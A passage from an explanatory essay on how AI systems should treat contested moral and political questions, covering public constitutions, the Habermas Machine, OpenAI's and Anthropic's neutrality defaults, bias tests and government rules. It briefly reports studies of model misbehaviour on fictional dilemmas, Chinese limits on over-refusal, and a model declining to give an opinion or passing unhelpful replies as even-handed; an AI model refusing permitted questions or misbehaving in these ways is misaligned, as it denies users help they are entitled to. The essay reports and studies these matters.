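A statement with 95% support in the larger group and 50% in the smaller scores 0.475. One with 75% support in each scores 0.5625, even though the first has more supporters overall. The lowest-scoring statement to be included scored about 0.72, so either group could block a statement by withholding its agreement. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The objection is right about any minority too small or scattered to form its own opinion group, but not quite right about the two opinion groups, since the larger could not simply outvote the smaller.

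As with the worst-off rule, the number of groups matters. If 88% of each group agrees with a statement, it passes with two groups, scoring 0.77, but fails with three, scoring 0.68. The researchers chose the cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, as many as the one Anthropic was already using, rather than basing the cut-off on a theory of consent.

About half of the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's, but the public's put more emphasis on objectivity, balanced information and accessibility for people with disabilities. The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. In this kind of training, a model compares responses against the written principles, doing some of the work that human raters would otherwise do.

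The two models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and people found them about equally helpful. Raters judged the model with Anthropic's constitution slightly more harmless, but the difference was only just larger than chance would explain. The public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested, including disability.

The constitution was meant to represent the public, but in a survey test, the public's model matched the opinions of every political group less well than the other model did, by 2 to 3 percentage points. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion, which follows from a public demand for impartiality. People may want an AI system to behave differently from how they themselves answer surveys.

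The tests did not measure how faithfully the model followed its constitution. In early 2025, *C3AI* still described how closely a model follows a specific principle as uninvestigated. Huang and colleagues also left the model to decide how to weigh principles against each other. Two people might both vote for "respect human autonomy" and "encourage the common good", but disagree about which matters more when a family is choosing a care home.

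### The Habermas Machine

Voting on statements gives people little chance to respond to one another. Researchers at Google DeepMind tried to provide that chance with a system they named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments that tested the system with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, usually in groups of five.

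Each group member privately writes a paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many group statements, and a second predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines these predictions using a voting rule whose result is little affected by near-identical drafts. The members then rank the best drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The system uses the criticisms to write revised statements, and the members vote again.

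Participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were trained and paid a bonus for popular statements, but they were not professionals. Group members also moved closer to agreement. The larger side's lead on a question grew by about 8 percentage points on average, and in one set of experiments the proportion of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%. Groups did not converge in this way when people only read and rated each other's opinions.

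To see how minorities fared, the researchers used another program to place every opinion and group statement on a line between agreement and disagreement. They then estimated the minority's weight *w* in

statement's position = (1 − *w*) × majority's position + *w* × minority's position.

Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their weight in the first statements was 0.29. In the statements revised after the criticisms, their weight rose to 0.36, somewhat more than their share of the groups.

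But a larger share of the text does not necessarily mean more influence over people. Opinion moved towards the majority more often than away from it, with the majority growing in 29% to 32% of discussions and the minority in 20% to 26%. The researchers found no sign that this came from showing people too many statements on the majority's side. Members of the minority may have been persuaded by better arguments, or they may have conformed once they saw where the group stood. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, and the difference is important for a minority.

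In a follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) point out that a developer could change the voting rule to give minorities more weight. They also identify a weakness that no voting rule would fix. If the system predicts rankings less accurately for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words, the simulated election misrepresents their votes.

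Tessler and colleagues also worry that seeking approval from thousands of people would produce short, bland statements. They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the results in stages. This would make the process easier to check, but it could disadvantage minorities. A 30% minority spread at random would outnumber the majority at only about 5% of the tables. If each table's statement gave only the larger side's view, the minority's view would be lost at most tables in the first stage, so the statements would need to record dissent.

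*Habermolt (2026)* has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because few people have time to keep reading and replying. This could include carers who can't spare an evening. However, when a representative concedes a point, the person it represents has not been persuaded.

### Do consensus procedures drop the hard questions?

Both experiments rewarded statements that most people could accept. The obvious objection is that such procedures settle questions on which people already mostly agreed and drop those that divide groups.

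In the American experiment, the researchers anticipated this issue and supplied two example statements, one that an AI should put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and one that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. Both were among the statements that failed for lack of agreement across the opinion groups, and the final constitution takes neither side. The care-home dispute is close to an instance of the same question.

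If a constitution leaves a question out, the model still has to respond to the daughter, and the rest of its training will shape the response. That training often favours the more common view, so a minority that blocks a principle may still object to the model's default response.

There is a good case for leaving such questions out of a constitution, because it applies to every user and a bare majority should perhaps not be able to write its own view of liberty into it. The British experiment also suggests that a consensus procedure can record a disagreement instead of hiding it. Tessler and colleagues say that people may endorse a statement as a fair account of a "settled disagreement" without sharing all its views. Such a statement works well as an Overton answer, but an accurate description of both sides does not determine whether a filter should remove a post.

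More discussion won't always help. In a trial with 200 people chosen to represent the British population, opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five of nine questions, but it didn't move on Brexit. Some critics also think agreement is the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs (2026)* reports Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together, and that Habermas himself did not want deliberation steered towards agreement.

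A consensus procedure therefore needs a second stage for whatever it leaves out. The developer should publish the rejected statements with each group's support for them, so that nobody assumes the groups agreed on those questions. It should then check whether each disputed question really needs a single outcome. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to friends choosing a restaurant, who may do better to split up than to take a minority somewhere it hates. The forum could let members hide posts that upset them, or give the congregation its own board where members accept being admonished by name. A government that uses one system for all its citizens has less room to allow different outcomes.

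When only one outcome is possible, a compromise like rule C is worth looking for before anyone counts votes. If there is none, the developer has to use a lottery, a jury, the worst-off rule or a plain majority, and should choose the procedure and the groups before collecting the ratings. Once the ratings are known, the majority in the forum will have reason to argue for a vote, and the rest of the minority to insist on counting the congregation separately.

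## What do AI companies and governments now require?

The carers' forum could choose its rule by a vote, a jury or a lottery, but the companies behind the most popular chatbots have mostly written their own rules for questions that divide people. Some governments have added requirements. All of these rules affect what the daughter would read about her mother and the care home.

### OpenAI's objective default

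OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), a public document that describes how the company's models should behave, includes detailed rules for contested questions. On a factual question, the model should give the answer that the evidence best supports. On a moral question, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally present the relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. It should not stay neutral on violations of fundamental human rights, so if a user asks whether slavery should be legal, it should clearly answer that slavery is wrong. It should also give a plain answer when there is no serious opposing view, for example on whether tall people should be allowed to play sports.

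The daughter's question is personal as well as moral. The closest example in the document is a user who asks whether to break up with a boyfriend. OpenAI approves of telling the user that only they can decide, then asking when things started to change. It rejects simply recommending that the user leave him. A chatbot that followed this example would leave the decision to the daughter, but it might not give her the reasons on each side, which she needs more than a reminder that the choice is hers.

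Users and deploying companies may change the default, but only with an explicit instruction. Context or a user's history can override some weaker defaults but not this one, so the daughter's mention of a festival would not be enough to make the model lean towards family care. A company can, for example, instruct the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. OpenAI is stricter about ChatGPT, its own product, where customisation by outsiders must not introduce biases or omissions that could stop users from forming informed opinions.

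OpenAI has since updated the document more than once, most recently on October 29, 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models now need to understand people's values well enough to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. A Taiwanese news report by 林 (2026), *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*, confirms that models should still be objective by default. Users and companies that deploy the model can still ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model should not adopt one because it guesses that the user would like it.

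Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes two additions to the Model Spec. One explains how earlier conversations and stored memories should inform the model's understanding of what people want, and the other has the model follow relevant social norms by default. OpenAI may mainly have ordinary courtesy and professional standards in mind, but a country's norms about elder care are largely those of its majority. A model that followed them without accounting for whose they are would lose some of the neutrality that the objective default is meant to secure.

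A passage that Mowshowitz quotes offers some protection by warning against a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants. But he complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases. The daughter's case is difficult. If the chatbot remembers that she praised family care a year ago, it should presumably consider this, but it should not treat the question as settled.

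### Equal or proportional attention

Anthropic trains Claude to treat political viewpoints with "equal depth, engagement, and analytical rigor". The principle comes from Claude's constitution, which Anthropic calls the final authority on its vision for the model. The constitution compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who has to serve people on both sides of a deep divide. When informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous, as with the ethics of abortion, Claude should by default give balanced information and not volunteer an opinion. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should report it plainly, even if some people will dislike the answer. A company that deploys Claude may turn off the default of balance, for instance in an app for practising debates.

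The two companies' defaults divide attention differently, though they look alike. In its 2025 version, OpenAI asked the model to give each perspective attention in proportion to how widely it is accepted and how well the evidence supports it. If the evidence on elder care favours neither side, OpenAI's rule, taken literally, would devote about 700 words of a 1,000-word answer to independence and 300 to family care, while equal treatment would give each 500.

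Equal treatment is better for a minority of 30%, whose reasons take as long to explain as the majority's. It is harder to defend for a minority of 3%, because it would make a rare view look common. The proportional rule avoids this problem, but it requires a choice of population in which to measure how widely a view is accepted. If 70% of this country favours independence while most people in the world favour family care, national and worldwide counts would give opposite majorities. OpenAI's text doesn't specify which count to use. It also gives particular weight to views that reliable sources support, which is sensible for facts but may disadvantage a community that has published little about its customs.

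OpenAI defends its default by arguing that an assistant should help humanity, not shape it. It admits that the model may therefore stay neutral on matters that some people consider morally wrong. In March 2026, OpenAI gave a similar reason for having models follow people's instructions rather than the company's own view of what is good for society. The weakness in this defence is that OpenAI still decides which questions are open. Its examples treat slavery as a closed question and affirmative action as an open one. Most people would probably accept both classifications, but someone who believes basic equality requires affirmative action would not, and she has no say in the decision.

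The public has had some say in OpenAI's Model Spec. The company asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank four possible responses to each of a set of prompts, turned the rankings into guidelines, and changed parts of the Spec after internal review. People's preferences often already matched the text. But a worldwide sample of this size can't represent the divisions within a country. If the participants had come equally from 20 countries, each country would have had about 50, and a minority of 2% would have had one participant. OpenAI's staff also made the final decision on which disagreements led to changes.

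Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. This ranking helps determine whether a person can stop a model, but not which side of a moral dispute the model's answers should favour. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training when THE Journal reported on it in September 2026.

### How the companies test themselves

In November 2025, Anthropic published a test of political even-handedness. The researchers wrote 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair contained the same kind of request from opposite political sides, such as requests for an essay in favour of each party's health policy. A Claude model judged whether the two responses were equally helpful and thorough. It rated Gemini 2.5 Pro even-handed on 97% of the pairs, Grok 4 on 96%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 94%, GPT-5 on 89% and Llama 4 on 66%. Newer models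 have since replaced most of these.

The test compares two answers, so a model can pass it by writing an equally good one-sided essay for each party, which is what a steered answer requires. The daughter asks one question and reads one reply, so it matters to her whether that reply includes the other view. Anthropic measured this separately and found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged opposing views in 28% of its responses. The low figure isn't necessarily a fault, because many of the prompts asked for only one side. The topics also came from American politics, so a model that treats Democrats and Republicans alike could still be unfair to a religious minority in another country.

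Anthropic used Claude to grade Claude, which could bias the results, so it also had GPT-5 grade 250 of the prompts. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders' ratings differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of responses even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but hadn't done what the user asked. Either standard is defensible. If a chatbot writes a speech for one side but only politely summarizes the debate for the other, it has treated neither user with hostility, but it has fulfilled only one user's request.

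*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) tested how closely OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec as a whole. The test used 596 short conversations covering 225 of the Spec's clauses, each with a note on what would count as compliance. GPT-5 Thinking graded every response five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counted as compliant. Compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking.

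The highest-scoring model was also the grader, which may have helped it a little. Its two-point lead over GPT-5.4 Thinking could easily be due to chance. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the scores don't reflect how important each clause is or how often it applies in real use. The test averaged fewer than three conversations per clause, so it provides little evidence about the objective default in particular. The conversations were also simple and included no attempts to trick the model.

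Human judges have rated models less favorably. In the approval study by Stray and his colleagues, liberals liked GPT's usual answers clearly better than conservatives did, but the gap almost vanished when the researchers asked GPT for a paragraph on each side. So the model could write the kind of answer OpenAI wants it to give by default, but did not reliably do so unless asked.

### Neutrality as a condition of sale

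The United States government requires the language models it buys to be neutral. President Trump set this requirement in an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which he signed on July 23, 2025. It applies only to models that federal agencies buy, though companies often sell much the same model to the public.

The order has two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to be truthful about facts, to prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires them to be nonpartisan tools. Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order therefore allows a steered answer if the daughter requests it, and apparently also allows a disclosed bias.

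The order names "diversity, equity, and inclusion" among the ideological biases to be kept out, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025). Supporters of such programmes see them as a way of giving people equal standing, while opponents see them as discrimination. By classing one side's position as bias, the order takes a position on a contested moral question.

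The detailed rules are milder than the order's title. Russell Vought (2025), director of the Office of Management and Budget, issued them in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. Every seller of a language model must provide its acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a summary of the model's training, risks and test results, and a way to report outputs that violate the principles. Agencies may ask for more, including the standing instructions the model receives, the results of bias tests, and any changes made to comply with another government's rules. Agencies should generally not demand sensitive technical data such as the model's internal settings. If a seller refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract.

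Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to adopt these rules. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert lists them as expiring on December 11, 2027 unless the office extends them. National security systems are exempt, though Vought encourages agencies to apply the rules to them too.

There is a good case for some rule of this kind, because people of every political view pay for the government's systems and many have to use them. A citizen who dislikes a benefits office's chatbot can't take her application to a competitor. Published instructions and test results would also let outsiders check for bias in any direction. The danger is that the rules don't define an ideological judgement or set a threshold for neutrality. Each agency therefore has to decide for itself, and the administration that runs the agencies takes a side in many of the disputes.

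The word "intentionally" matters most for minorities, because a rule against deliberate bias can protect a bias that arose by default. Suppose a developer trains a model on a majority vote of its raters, and the model then recommends independence to everyone. Nobody intended this, so the ban on intentional judgements doesn't clearly apply, although the model may still fail the general demand for neutrality. If the developer then gives extra weight to the minority's raters to restore their family-centred view, that choice is deliberate, and a hostile official could call it ideological.

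The order may also affect AI outside government. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic highlighted its political neutrality as the administration intensified its campaign against "woke AI". The timing doesn't show that the campaign changed Claude, and Anthropic also has commercial reasons to want the trust of both parties.

### China and India

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect in August 2023, require providers of public-facing chatbots to uphold core socialist values, an official list of twelve that includes harmony, equality and patriotism. The Measures prohibit content that undermines national unity or promotes ethnic hatred, and require providers to prevent discrimination on grounds such as ethnicity, belief and sex.

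*Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a Chinese technical document of February 2024, also requires providers to keep at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse and at least 500 that it should not. The model may refuse no more than 5% of the second set. That set must include questions about China's beliefs, customs and ethnic groups, so a provider can't comply by having its chatbot refuse every question about minorities.

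Defenders of these rules can argue that a country with 56 officially recognised ethnic groups needs shared values, and that the ban on ethnic hatred protects small groups most. But the ban protects a minority's dignity better than its opinions. If officials regard a demand for more schooling in Tibetan or Uyghur as a threat to national unity, a chatbot may be unable to present it as a reasonable view, no matter how many Tibetans or Uyghurs hold it. An Overton answer would cover only the views the state permits. The same chatbot might well set out several views on elder care, where no such political interest is at stake.

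The government of India, a democracy with far more religious and linguistic variety than most countries, has also objected to a chatbot's political answers. In February 2024, a user asked Google's Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, and the model replied that some experts had described his policies that way. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a minister, said the answer broke Indian law. In March, the information technology ministry advised companies that their models must not permit bias or threaten the integrity of elections, and that untested models needed the government's permission. It dropped the permission requirement two weeks later, after criticism from the industry. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* of November 2025 rely mainly on existing laws and voluntary measures.

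The Indian government also funds BharatGen, a project to build models for the country's many languages. This could help people whom English-language products exclude. But building a model for a language doesn't settle whose values it will express, because speakers of the same language disagree about caste, religion and much else. The comparison of neutral articles in 16 languages found no sign that a model's slant in a language follows the values of that language's speakers.

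### Who judges what is neutral

Suppose the imagined country's parliament requires every public office to use a neutral chatbot. The minority could cite this law to object to an answer that treats family care as old-fashioned. But if officials from the majority judge the complaint, they may see "Ask your mother what she wants and do that" as common sense and a sentence about a child's duty as ideology. The law would then make the majority's view the official meaning of neutral.

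Such officials could judge honestly and still favor a slanted answer. In the approval study, each side slightly preferred an answer that gave only its own view, so a panel drawn from one side would tend to do the same. A law could reduce this problem by requiring judges from both sides and a published test. Vought's guidance mentions pairs of prompts on political topics, which would be suitable evidence, but lets agencies decide whether to ask for them.

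Companies face a similar problem when they grade their own models, but they compete with one another, and users can compare their models' answers. A government removes that check if it sets the standard for every chatbot in the country, but leaves most of it in place if it sets the standard only for the chatbots it buys.

### Do written principles govern behaviour?

Anthropic warns that Claude may not always reflect the constitution's ideals, and OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully follow the new Model Spec, according to 林. Written principles affect a model mainly through training. Anthropic uses a method it calls character training, which rewards Claude for responses that reflect the traits Anthropic wants, including equal treatment of political views.

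In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues tested how far such training carries over to new situations. They trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories of AI systems behaving well also helped. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its score on the test but not its behaviour in separate audits.

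This supports explaining principles to a model rather than drilling it on examples. It may be relevant to Mowshowitz's view that OpenAI's document consists of rules of action while Anthropic's emphasises character. But Kutasov and colleagues tested whether a model misbehaves, not whether it treats two sides of a moral dispute fairly. An honest model could still describe family care less warmly than independence.

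More recent evidence is less encouraging. Lindsey, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because some kinds of training can carry over well while many others do not. The experiment with a public constitution also found only modest differences in behaviour.

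A good score on political topics is therefore weak evidence about the family advice the daughter would get. Claude may have learned to be even-handed when it recognises a party-political dispute, such as one over taxes or gun control. Her question mentions no party and may look like a request for practical help, so Claude could answer it with the majority's assumptions. A developer could test for this by giving the model pairs of questions from families with opposite values and asking people on both sides to judge the replies.
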